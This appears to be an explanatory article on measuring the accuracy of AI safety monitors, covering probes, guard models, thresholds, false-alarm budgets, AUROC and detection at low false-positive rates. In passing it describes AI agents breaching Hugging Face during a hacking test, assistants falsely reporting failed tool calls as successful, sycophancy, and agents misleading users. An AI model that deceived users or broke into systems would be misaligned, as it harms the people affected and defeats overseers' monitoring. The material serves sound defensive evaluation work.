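# How to Report the Accuracy of AI Safety Monitors: AUROC, Detection at Low False-Positive Rates, and Separate Results for Unfamiliar Data

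## Monitors, thresholds and the cost of false alarms

A safety monitor scores an AI model's inputs, outputs, reasoning or internal activity for signs of harmful behaviour. Developers run monitors alongside language models because models sometimes produce dangerous output even after safety training. The paper *Activation Monitoring* calls the monitor "a second layer of defense". If the score exceeds a set threshold, the monitor raises an alarm, which may stop a response halfway, send a conversation to a human reviewer or pause an experiment.

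A monitor can err by missing a harmful case or by raising an alarm on a harmless one. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) calls the probabilities of these errors the missed detection risk and the false alarm risk, and matches them to the type II and type I errors of classical statistics. Harmful cases are rare in most traffic, so even a low false alarm risk can produce far more false alarms than correct ones.

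### What a monitor reads and returns

Activation probes are the monitors that need the least computation. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model processes text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Each layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash produces one vector of activations for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the prompt. The probe takes the vectors from a layer near the middle of the model and reduces them to a single score for the whole prompt. The simplest version multiplies each vector by a fixed set of learned weights and averages the results over all tokens. Gemini computes the activations anyway, so only the probe adds computation. Running a second language model of comparable ability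 on every request could double the computation.

That second language model is a guard model, which is trained or prompted to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an early one from Meta. Its input contains a written policy with numbered categories of harm, the conversation, and an instruction to assess either the user's messages or the assistant's. Its output is "safe", or "unsafe" followed by a list of the violated categories. Because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the probability of "unsafe" as the first token of the answer can serve as a score.

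Other monitors read what a model writes while it works on a task. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes this "chain of thought" as a kind of thinking aloud about what the model is trying to do. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes monitors that check the available reasoning, the agent's tool actions and the sequence of its activity for signs of deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage and similar behaviour. The monitors' results go to a system that notifies security and research staff, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour.

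### From scores to alarms

To turn a monitor's scores into alarms, someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the alarm goes off. A single number can be enough for a probe, but a monitor that scores text as it appears may need a small rule. HaloGuard 2.0, a guard model built at the company Astroware (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026, *HaloGuard 2.0*), estimates the probability of harm at every token of a response. A single cut-off on those probabilities would fire on isolated spikes, so the developers stop the response if one token reaches 0.975 or two tokens in a row both reach 0.70. Scores of 0.50, 0.71, 0.74 would therefore stop the response, but 0.72, 0.50, 0.71 would not, because the two high scores are not consecutive. The developers rejected rules that wait for a long run of high scores, because such rules can never catch a harmful answer of three tokens, and few benchmarks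 contain enough short answers to reveal this failure.

Whatever form the rule takes, it sorts every case into one of four cells. The table below shows these cells for an invented but plausible service that handles 1,000,000 agent runs, 100 of them harmful.

| | Harmful runs | Benign runs |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 9,999 |
| No alarm | 20 | 989,901 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |

The true-positive rate (TPR), also known as recall, is the share of harmful cases that raise an alarm, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign cases that raise an alarm, here 9,999 out of 999,900, or 1%. Each rate uses counts from a single column. Precision uses counts from the top row and is the share of alarms that are real, here 80 out of 10,079. The base rate is the share of all traffic that is harmful, here 100 in a million, or 0.01%.

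Lowering the threshold raises more alarms, so the TPR and the FPR rise or stay the same. Raising it does the opposite. Plotting the TPR against the FPR at every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which runs from the corner where nothing raises an alarm to the corner where everything does. AUROC, the most common single score for a monitor, is the area under this curve. An operator has to choose one point on the curve, called the operating point, and accept its TPR and FPR.

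The choice of operating point can greatly change a monitor's apparent quality. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes guard models that sort text into safe, controversial and unsafe. Strict mode counts "controversial" as unsafe and loose mode counts it as safe, so each model has two operating points. On a set of prompts called ToxicChat, the largest version gets an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On another set, Aegis, strict mode does better, with 91.4 against 76.0 in loose mode. The reported average of 90.0 uses the better mode for each benchmark. An operator cannot pick modes this way on live traffic, which arrives without labels, and using either mode throughout would have given a lower average.

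### Why rare harm produces mostly false alarms

Fewer than 1% of the alarms in the table are real, even though an FPR of 1% sounds strict and a TPR of 80% sounds respectable. A reviewer would open about 125 false alarms for every true one. If the monitor caught all 100 harmful runs at the same FPR, precision would rise only from 0.8% to 1.0%, because the 9,999 false alarms would remain.

If the operator raises the threshold until the FPR falls to 0.1% and the TPR drops to 50%, there are about 1,000 false alarms and 50 true ones, so roughly 5% of alarms are real. The operator misses 30 more harmful runs than before but avoids about 9,000 false alarms. For half of all alarms to be real at a TPR of 80%, the FPR would have to be about 0.008%, or 80 false alarms in the million runs.

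The general formula, with b for the base rate, is

precision = (TPR × b) / (TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b)).

When b is tiny, the second term of the denominator is much larger than the first unless the FPR is tiny too. Axelsson (1999) made this argument about software that detects computer break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, and concluded that the false-alarm rate is what limits the software's performance.

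Test sets tend to hide the problem because many of them contain about as many harmful cases as benign ones. On 1,000 of each, the monitor in the table would raise 800 true alarms and 10 false ones, for a precision of 98.8%. The ROC curve would look the same as on live traffic, since neither of its axes depends on the base rate. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service in English, Ukrainian and the mixed speech known as Surzhyk, therefore recomputes precision for assumed base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. It uses the pessimistic end of the confidence interval for both recall and FPR, because otherwise a test with no observed false positives would yield a precision of 100% at any base rate.

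The precision of the monitor in the table depends heavily on the assumed base rate. It would be about 45% at a base rate of 1% and about 90% at 10%. Operators seldom know the true base rate, because they would need a reliable count of the harmful cases their monitor missed. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) recommends that evaluations of deepfake defences state the base rate alongside the precision. The same practice would suit safety monitors, since readers who disagree with the assumed base rate could then substitute another.

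### How many false alarms an operator can afford

The highest FPR an operator can tolerate depends on how much traffic the service has and how many alarms the team can handle. A team that can examine 200 alarms a day can tolerate an FPR of about 0.02% on a service with a million runs a day, or 2% on one with 10,000, so no FPR is good or bad in itself. The FPR an operator chooses is its false-alarm budget, and *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) notes that monitors for deployed agents have tight false-alarm budgets.

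OpenAI aims to extend its chain-of-thought monitoring to all workloads where a model is connected to tools, and it has already searched millions of past runs for misbehaviour. If staff receive a page and cannot establish within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive, the company expects them to pause the activity in question. If 0.1% of a million harmless runs led to such a page, staff would receive 1,000 pages. Investigating each for up to 30 minutes would take as much as 500 hours, and staff would be expected to pause any run they could not clear in that time. OpenAI also claims that its present monitoring system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, but it comes from the company itself, with hindsight, and concerns only detection. Judging the operating point would also require the number of false pages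 at the same setting.

A higher FPR is acceptable when a false alarm uses only some computing time. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, studies pairs of monitors at Anthropic. The first monitor uses little compute and screens all prompts, then passes the suspicious ones to a second monitor that uses more. The researchers assume that harmful prompts make up a negligible fraction of real traffic, so the average compute per prompt is that of the first monitor plus f times that of the second, where f is the first monitor's FPR, the share of harmless prompts it passes on. An FPR of 5% would overwhelm a human review team, but here it means that the second monitor runs on one harmless prompt in twenty. The risk is that the second monitor never checks a harmful prompt that the first one misses. The researchers still judge whether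 the whole system is fit for production by its performance at low FPR.

Another approach is to assign a weight to each kind of error and use the weights to set the threshold. Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold to minimise a weighted average of error rates, in which false alarms on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50 and missed attacks a weight of 5. At the base rate in the table, this treats one missed attack as about as bad as 1,000 false alarms, because the weights apply to rates, and one percentage point of FPR is about 10,000 runs while one percentage point of missed attacks is a single run. The operator has to decide whether that ratio is right, but the ratio is hard to see from the weights alone, which suggest a strong preference for avoiding false alarms.

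### Slices, behaviour families and unfamiliar data

A single FPR for all benign runs can hide large differences between kinds of traffic. A slice is a subset of the evaluation data whose results are reported separately, such as one domain, one language or one type of user request. Kramár and colleagues made a separate slice for harmless questions about cybersecurity, such as a request to explain a well-known data breach. At the same threshold, the probe they selected for further study raised false alarms on 0.7% of short everyday prompts, 6.7% of these security questions, and 11.5% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. A company whose customers are mostly security engineers would therefore get about ten times as many false alarms, or more, as it would expect from the rate for everyday prompts.

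Harmful cases similarly divide into behaviour families, which are groups of cases of the same kind. The benchmark in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) includes several. One is extreme sycophancy, in which the assistant reinforces whatever the user believes instead of answering truthfully. Another is deception about tool calls, in which a function returns an error and the assistant tells the user that the call succeeded.

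Data are in-distribution for a monitor when they come from the same source as the data used to train it or set its threshold, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when they differ in kind from those data. The tool-call family shows how OOD data can cause errors. In the training conversations of Feng and colleagues, function calls always succeed and carry the label "safe". A guard model trained on these conversations can learn the rule that conversations with function calls are safe, and then classify a conversation as safe even though the call fails and the assistant lies about it.

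Harmless data can also be OOD. The benchmark includes 500 safe conversations machine-translated into Swahili. None should raise an alarm, but a monitor trained only on English may give them unusual scores. Feng and colleagues set their threshold so that 1% of the safe in-distribution conversations score above it, but the share of Swahili conversations above it may be different.

Whether a failure counts as OOD depends on the monitor. Commercial guard models are trained on such large safety datasets that few known failures are OOD for them. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own monitors on a deliberately narrow set of conversations, which they checked for examples of the behaviours they meant to exclude.

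## What AUROC measures and what it leaves out

AUROC condenses the ROC curve into one number, so researchers can compare monitors before choosing a threshold. It can be defined as an area or as a probability, and the two definitions always give the same value.

### An area and a probability

AUROC is the area under the curve of TPR against FPR, which equals the average TPR over all FPRs from 0 to 1. It is also the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random benign one, with ties counting half. Sameni (2025) derives one definition from the other with calculus in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves*, but a small example is enough to show why they agree.

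Suppose a monitor gives four harmful cases the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and five benign cases the scores 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. There are 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one harmful and one benign case. The harmful cases at 0.9 and 0.8 each outscore all five benign cases, the one at 0.6 outscores four, and the one at 0.4 outscores three. The monitor scores the harmful case higher in 5 + 5 + 4 + 3 = 17 of the 20 pairs, so its AUROC is 17/20 = 0.85.

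Lowering the threshold from above the highest score traces the curve. The threshold first passes the harmful cases at 0.9 and 0.8, which raises the TPR to 50% while the FPR stays at zero. The benign case at 0.7 then raises the FPR to 20%. The harmful case at 0.6 raises the TPR to 75%, the benign case at 0.5 raises the FPR to 40%, and the harmful case at 0.4 raises the TPR to 100%. The area under the curve consists of five strips, each 0.2 wide, with heights of 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1 and 1, and their areas add up to 0.85. Each strip belongs to one benign case, and its height is the share of harmful cases that score above that benign case, so the total area equals the share of harmful-benign pairs in which the harmful case scores higher.

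A monitor that scores at random has an AUROC of about 0.5, and one that scores every harmful case above every benign one has an AUROC of 1. A value below 0.5 means that benign cases tend to outscore harmful ones. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score in the example would leave it at 0.85, although a threshold of 0.5 would then catch nothing.

The rule for ties matters for guard models that return only a verdict. If the monitor from the earlier table, with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1%, returned only "alarm" or "no alarm", every pair with the same verdict would be a tie, and the monitor's AUROC would be (0.80 + 0.99) / 2 = 0.895. A graded score that also ranked cases correctly within each verdict would raise the AUROC without changing any alarms. Comparing AUROC therefore puts verdict-only monitors at an unfair disadvantage against monitors that return graded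 scores.

### The case for a metric without a threshold

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, studied how much information about lying a language model's activations contain. They trained several kinds of activation probe on examples of deception and tested them on four other sets of lies. They chose AUROC as their main metric because it does not depend on a threshold and measures how well truthful and deceptive states separate. They acknowledge that a deployed lie detector needs a strict limit on false positives, but leave that analysis to later work.

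They also report recall at the default threshold of 0.5, and these figures show why an untuned threshold is a poor basis for comparing probes. In one test set, the model answers multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects in a harmful context, and an answer counts as a lie if it contradicts a belief the model showed earlier. The table shows results for three probes that read activations from about a fifth of the way through Mistral-Small-3.1-24B.

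| Probe | AUROC | Recall at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 96% |
| Truth2D (reduces the activations to two dimensions first) | 0.64 | 39% |
| Mass-mean (uses the difference between the average truthful and average deceptive activations) | 0.62 | 0% |

Judged on recall alone, the first probe looks excellent and the third useless, though they rank the answers almost equally well. But the first probe must raise many false alarms. A ROC curve never falls as the FPR increases, so the area under it to the right of an operating point is at least TPR × (1 − FPR). The first probe has a TPR of 0.96 and a total area of 0.64, so its FPR must be at least about one third.

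AUROC can also show that a probe works backwards, scoring honest answers above lies. In another test set, the model falsely denies knowing how to carry out a hazardous task. The logistic probe's recall was 1% at the shallower layer, which alone would suggest that it found nothing. But its AUROC was 0.14, meaning that honest answers outscored lies in about 86% of pairs, so the activations clearly held some relevant information. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents a plain fabrication in the opposite way to a denial made under safety pressure. That is one possible reading, but they also say that the gap between their synthetic training data and the test prompts probably contributed, and AUROC cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

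AUROC has another advantage: like the ROC curve, it does not depend on the base rate. In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) simulated three classifiers on sets of 10,000 cases in which 1%, 10% or 50% were positive, repeating each simulation 1,000 times. Each classifier's median AUROC was the same at all three proportions. The AUROC measured on a test set should therefore hold for live traffic if both contain the same kinds of harmful and benign cases.

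The proviso matters because AUROC depends on which benign cases the test set contains. When Richardson and colleagues added copies of the lowest-scoring negative case to a real dataset on antibodies, AUROC rose. In the hand calculation, adding five benign cases with a score of 0.05 would likewise raise AUROC, to 37 correct pairs out of 40, or 0.925, although the difficult benign cases at 0.7 and 0.5 would still outscore the same harmful ones. Developers can thus raise a monitor's AUROC by padding the benign data with short everyday prompts. The mix of domains matters too. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) shows this for scores pooled over several groups.

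AUROC also uses every example, which helps when data are scarce. The TPR at 1% FPR depends on the highest 1% of benign scores, which is a single score in a set of 100 benign cases. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) gives both metrics for its probes but marks the TPR at 1% FPR as unavailable for any test set with fewer than 100 negatives. AUROC has no such minimum, although it is still imprecise on a small set.

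AUROC suits early research, when nobody yet knows where a monitor will run or how harmful its errors will be. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) recommends it for this situation because AUROC rises by the same amount whichever ranking mistake is corrected.

### How little the low end of the curve counts

AUROC's equal weighting of all FPRs is a drawback when an operator has a limit on false alarms. FPRs between 0 and 1% take up one hundredth of the horizontal axis, so they contribute at most 0.01 to the area. A monitor that catches no harmful runs at FPRs below 1% and all of them at 1% and above has an AUROC of 0.99. On the service with a million runs described earlier, that monitor would have to raise about 10,000 false alarms to catch any harmful runs.

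A monitor with a much lower AUROC can be far more useful. Suppose such a monitor scores 80% of harmful cases above every benign case and scores the other 20% no differently from benign ones. Its AUROC is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90, and it catches 80% of harmful cases with no false alarms.

AUROC guarantees some detection at 1% FPR only when it exceeds 0.99. If t is the TPR at 1% FPR, the area to the left of that point is at most 0.01 × t and the area to the right at most 0.99, so

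t ≥ 1 − (1 − AUROC) / 0.01.

An AUROC of 0.995 guarantees a TPR of at least 50% at 1% FPR, and 0.999 guarantees at least 90%. At 0.99 or below, the guaranteed minimum is zero. At 0.1% FPR, the AUROC must exceed 0.999 to guarantee any TPR above zero.

### Estimating detection at 1% FPR from AUROC

Few monitors are as extreme as these, and if we assume a shape for the score distributions, we can use AUROC to estimate the detection rate at a given false-positive rate. The usual assumption, called the binormal model, is that both distributions are normal. The simplest version also assumes that they have the same variance.

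Scores here are shifted and scaled so that benign scores have mean 0, harmful scores have mean d, and both groups have standard deviation 1. The distance between the two means is then d. Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

To find the AUROC, draw one harmful and one benign score at random and subtract the benign from the harmful. The difference is also normal, with mean d and variance 1 + 1 = 2. It is positive with probability Φ(d/√2), and this is the probability that the harmful case outscores the benign one. Hence

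AUROC = Φ(d/√2), or d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC).

*Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) uses this relation in the second form, to simulate data with a chosen AUROC.

The threshold comes from the benign scores alone. One per cent of a standard normal distribution lies above 2.326, so a threshold there gives an FPR of 1%. The TPR is the share of harmful scores above the same point:

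TPR at 1% FPR = Φ(d − 2.326).

For an AUROC of 0.95, Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645 and d is 1.645 × √2, or about 2.326. The threshold therefore falls on the mean of the harmful scores, and the monitor catches half of the harmful cases. The table gives other values and includes a column for a false-positive budget of 0.1%, where the threshold is 3.090.

| AUROC | Distance d | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
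|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.19 | 13% | 3% |
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 30% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 2.33 | 50% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 3.29 | 83% | 58% |

Small differences in AUROC near the top of its scale therefore correspond to large differences in detection. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.90 would miss 70% of harmful cases at a 1% false-positive rate and 90% at a 0.1% rate.

### Why monitors with equal AUROC can differ

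The figures in the table depend on the assumption of equal variances. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) gives formulas for the general case. If the harmful scores have mean m and standard deviation s, while the benign scores keep mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the formulas become

AUROC = Φ(m / √(1 + s²)) and TPR at 1% FPR = Φ((m − 2.326) / s).

Among monitors with an AUROC of 0.90, the share of harmful cases caught at 1% FPR is about 4% if the harmful scores are half as spread out as the benign ones (s = 0.5), 30% if the spreads are equal, and 61% if the harmful scores are twice as spread out (s = 2). A wide spread puts many harmful scores far above the benign range, though it leaves others deep inside it. Tightly bunched harmful scores are higher than most benign scores, but few of them exceed the threshold that only 1% of benign scores pass.

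The tightly bunched monitor is the better one when false alarms do little harm. At an FPR of 50%, it catches 99.8% of harmful cases, while the widely spread one catches about 92%. When ROC curves cross, as these do, a higher AUROC does not show which monitor is better at a given false-positive budget. Sameni uses the term "global dominance" for a curve that lies above another everywhere, and "local dominance" for one that is higher only over part of the range. An operator with a fixed budget needs the monitor with local dominance at that budget.

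Richardson and colleagues showed this by simulating two classifiers, with scores between 0 and 1 drawn from beta distributions. Their settings imply that both classifiers have an AUROC of exactly 0.80, but that at 1% FPR the first catches about 32% of positives and the second about 4%. The second catches more only when the FPR exceeds about 28%, which is far beyond what any review team could handle. Computing the area over low FPRs alone distinguishes the two classifiers, and the next section covers that variant.

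The mapping fails even more severely when cases form clusters. For example, the monitor that catches 80% of harmful cases with no false alarms has two groups of harmful cases, one that it detects easily and one that it cannot distinguish from benign cases. This would happen if a monitor recognised some behaviour families and not others. Clusters of benign cases can instead prevent detection at low FPRs. Suppose 10% of benign traffic consists of harmless security questions that outscore every harmful case, while the other 90% scores below every harmful case. The AUROC is again 0.90, but the monitor catches nothing at any FPR below 10%.

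Real probes show gaps of this kind. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had AI agents carry out everyday tasks, such as returning purchases and managing email, and used a language model to judge whether the agents' reports misled the user. They replayed the transcripts through an open-weight model and trained probes on its activations. The probe for outright false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. The equal-variance formula predicts a TPR of about 71% at 1% FPR, but the probe caught 7 of 37 deceptive runs (18.9%). It caught 56.8% at 2% FPR and all of them at 5%. A second detector, which also covered concealment and evasive wording, had a lower AUROC of 0.943 but caught almost the same share at 1% FPR (17.9%).

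The 18.9% is imprecise because it comes from only 37 deceptive runs. Its 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 34%, which is still far below 71%. The comparison is also imperfect because Zhang and colleagues set the FPR per harmless turn but measured the TPR per run. A run averages 16 turns, so flagging 1% of harmless turns probably means flagging more than 1% of runs. Limiting false positives to 1% of runs would probably lower the detection rate further.

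The formula comes closer for the deception probes in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. Their five AUROCs on unfamiliar data lie between 0.571 and 0.722, for which the formula predicts TPRs of about 2% to 7% at 1% FPR. The measured TPRs run from 1.8% to 7.5%, but their order doesn't match that of the AUROCs. The probe with the lowest AUROC, 0.571, caught 2.3% of deceptive cases, and one with an AUROC of 0.679 caught 1.8%, so neither is much use at 1% FPR. The confidence intervals for these two AUROCs do not overlap, so the second probe does rank cases better overall, but the difference of half a percentage point in TPR could easily be chance. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) reports recall at 1% FPR next to AUROC because this recall can matter more where the stakes are high and monitoring is costly.

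### AUPRC and the base rate

Researchers who distrust AUROC for rare events usually use AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at every threshold. They often compute this area as average precision, the mean of the precision at each harmful case in the ranking. In the hand example, the harmful cases are at ranks 1, 2, 4 and 6, where the precision is 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/6. The average is 0.85, which happens to match the AUROC.

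AUPRC is appealing because precision, unlike the FPR, shows when false alarms outnumber true ones. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to metrics for image analysis, warns that AUROC neglects precision when one class is rare. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) similarly advises that AUROC can be misleading when classes are severely imbalanced and that the precision-recall curve is often more informative.

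However, AUPRC depends on the base rate, which is the proportion of harmful cases in the test set. If ten benign cases shared each benign score in the example instead of one, the AUROC would still be 0.85, but the precision at the last two harmful cases would fall to 3/13 and 4/24, and the average precision to 0.60. With a hundred benign cases at each score, the average precision would be 0.51. The AUPRC of random guessing also changes, because it equals the base rate. An AUPRC from a test set that is half harmful is therefore a poor guide to performance on live traffic, and AUPRCs from test sets with different base rates are not comparable. Richardson and colleagues tried subtracting the random baseline, dividing by it, and rescaling, but none of these corrections worked, because the effect of the base rate depends on the shape of each classifier's curve.

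McDermott and colleagues trace the preference for AUPRC to a remark in a 2006 paper by Davis and Goadrich that ROC curves can look too optimistic when classes are very unequal in size. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 claiming that AUPRC is the better metric under class imbalance. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support. The 2006 paper, which was cited most often, discusses the curves but never claims that the area under either one is the better metric.

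AUROC and AUPRC differ because they weight false positives differently, not because of class imbalance. McDermott and colleagues prove that AUROC equals 1 minus the average FPR, where the average runs over thresholds placed at each harmful case's score. AUPRC uses the same FPRs but divides each by the share of all cases above that threshold. Few cases lie above a high threshold, so a benign case near the top of the ranking lowers AUPRC much more than one further down. The hand example has two adjacent pairs in the wrong order. Swapping the benign 0.7 with the harmful 0.6 raises the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.90 and the average precision from 0.85 to 0.92. Swapping the benign 0.5 with the harmful 0.4 also raises the AUROC to 0.90, but raises the average precision only to 0.89.

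Adding benign cases of the same kind as those already in the test set does not inflate AUROC. Neither AUROC nor AUPRC is better in general, and the choice depends on which errors matter more. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC where false alarms are much worse than misses, as in choosing molecules for expensive laboratory tests, and AUROC where misses are worse, as in early cancer screening. These recommendations conflict for a safety monitor with a small review team, because a missed case may be serious and the team cannot read many false alarms.

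Selecting improvements by AUPRC can also favour domains where harm is more common. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups, in which 5% and 1% of cases were positive. Selecting by AUPRC favoured the first group, and in the more realistic of two procedures it made the ranking within the second group worse. Selecting by AUROC improved the ranking within both. Their results on four real datasets were mixed where the groups had similar proportions of positives, and their formal proof assumes well-calibrated scores for the group where positives are rarer. The risk is therefore greatest for a monitor that covers domains with very different rates of harm.

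One attempt to fix AUPRC rescales precision and recall into "gains" to remove the dependence on the base rate. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for comparing performance across groups, implements this rescaling but notes that the full area under the resulting curve is often ill-defined when samples are small and positives are rare, as is usual in safety testing.

AUPRC can also vary with the software used to calculate it. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, ran ten popular tools on the same predictions from one classifier and got six different AUPRCs, from 0.416 to 0.684. The tools differ in how they draw the curve between points, especially when many cases share a score, as happens when a guard model returns only a few distinct values. Most of the tools agreed on AUROC. Anyone who publishes an AUPRC should therefore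 state the software, the method and the proportion of harmful cases in the test set.

An operator cannot tell from either area how many false alarms to expect. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which describes a challenge for software that detects early cancer in the oesophagus, makes this point about both metrics. The operator can estimate the number from a TPR and an FPR at a stated threshold by assuming a base rate.

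## Detection rate at a fixed low false-positive rate

An operator who must keep false alarms below a set limit needs to know what share of harmful cases the monitor catches within that limit. The TPR at a fixed FPR measures this share directly. However, it ignores the rest of the ROC curve and depends on only a few benign scores, so researchers have also tried several compromises between it and AUROC.

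### Reading the rate off a ROC curve

Let α be the highest FPR that the operator will accept. The TPR at FPR α is the highest TPR that any threshold achieves while keeping the FPR at or below α. The best threshold is the lowest one with no more than a share α of the benign scores above it, and the TPR is the share of harmful scores above that threshold. In the earlier example, the harmful scores were 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and the benign scores were 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. At α = 1%, none of the five benign cases may raise an alarm, so the threshold is 0.7 and the TPR is 50%. At α = 20%, one benign case may raise an alarm, so the threshold falls to 0.5 and the TPR rises to 75%.

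Guard models that return only a verdict need a convention for reporting TPR at a fixed FPR. The verdict-only monitor with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1% has no useful threshold within an FPR budget of 0.5%, so its TPR at that budget is zero. Linear interpolation between neighbouring points on the ROC curve would give 40%, but an operator could achieve that only by discarding half of the alarms at random.

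Low FPRs are easier to read on a logarithmic horizontal axis, which gives every factor of ten the same width, so the stretch from 0.1% to 1% is as wide as the one from 10% to 100%. The TPR at 1% FPR is the height of the curve above the 1% mark. The line for random guessing, a diagonal on ordinary axes, stays near the bottom of the plot at low FPRs and reaches a TPR of only 10% at an FPR of 10%. An FPR of zero cannot be shown on a logarithmic axis, and a test with 500 benign cases has no measurements between zero and 0.2%, which is one false alarm.

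### The argument from computer security

Designers of security software have long aimed for low false-positive rates. In machine learning, an influential argument for reporting detection rates at a low false-positive rate comes from privacy research. A membership inference attack tries to determine whether an example was in a model's training data, which could reveal, for instance, that someone's record was in a medical dataset. Rezaei and Liu (2020), in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, objected that earlier studies did not report how often the attacks mistook other examples for training data. They found that this false-positive rate was high enough to make the attacks impractical.

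*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) recommends reporting the TPR at an FPR such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and the full ROC curve on logarithmic axes. It compares two imaginary attacks. The first identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else, while the second is right about anybody 50.05% of the time. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first is a real threat to privacy, even though its AUROC is barely above one half.

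A real attack with the opposite profile labels an example as training data if the model's error on it is small. It reached 60% accuracy against an image classifier that Carlini and colleagues trained. But at an FPR of 0.1% it identified no training examples, and it did no better than chance at any FPR below 20%.

The argument applies only partly to safety monitors. Monitors also need to limit false alarms, so it still makes sense to measure them at a low FPR, but their TPR has to be high too. An attacker can succeed by identifying a few people with certainty, even if the attack misses everyone else, whereas a monitor that catches 0.1% of harmful runs with certainty still misses nearly all of them.

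### Choosing the false-positive rate

The right α is the highest false-positive rate acceptable in the monitor's deployment. Whether that is 5%, 1% or 0.1% depends on the response to an alarm.

At a 5% FPR, the natural response to a flag is to run a second, more expensive monitor. The pair's TPR then can't exceed the first monitor's TPR at 5% FPR, because the second monitor only checks what the first one flags.

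*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) uses 1% as an example of a share of flagged cases that users might accept. The TPR at 1% FPR therefore shows whether a monitor could act on users' requests by itself. The TPR at 0.1% FPR shows whether people could investigate every alarm or pause every flagged agent, though a very busy service may need an even lower FPR.

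Researchers disagree about what counts as low because they have different uses in mind. Carlini and colleagues consider false-positive rates between 3% and 40% too high to be meaningful for a privacy attack, while McKenzie and colleagues think 20% to 40% could be reasonable for flagging conversations internally.

The choice of α can decide whether a monitor looks good. In the *AgentDecept* results, the probe for false claims looks nearly useless at an α of 1% but perfect at 5%, so developers should fix α before seeing their results. Reporting the TPR at two or three values of α also shows how quickly detection improves as more false positives are allowed.

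A low α makes the result sensitive to labelling mistakes. Suppose a monitor separates harmful from benign cases perfectly, but 2% of the cases labelled benign are really harmful. These mislabelled cases score like the other harmful ones. At a 1% FPR, half of them lie above the threshold, and so do only half of the correctly labelled harmful cases. The measured TPR would therefore be 50% at 1% FPR and 5% at 0.1% FPR, while the AUROC would still be 0.99. Before publishing a low TPR, developers should read the highest-scoring cases labelled benign to check their labels.

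### Alternatives to a single point

Several other metrics either concentrate on low FPRs or report the FPR at a fixed detection rate. The table shows their values for the three monitors from the previous section, which all have an AUROC of 0.90. The monitors' score distributions are normal, and the columns give the spread of the harmful scores relative to the benign ones.

| Metric | Half the spread | Equal spread | Twice the spread |
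|---|---|---|---|
| TPR at 5% FPR | 34% | 57% | 73% |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 4% | 30% | 61% |
| TPR at 0.1% FPR | 0.05% | 10% | 46% |
| Partial AUROC, FPR 0 to 10% | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Log-space AUROC, FPR 0.1% to 10% | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| FPR at 95% TPR | 27% | 43% | 66% |
| Highest TPR × (1 − FPR) | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

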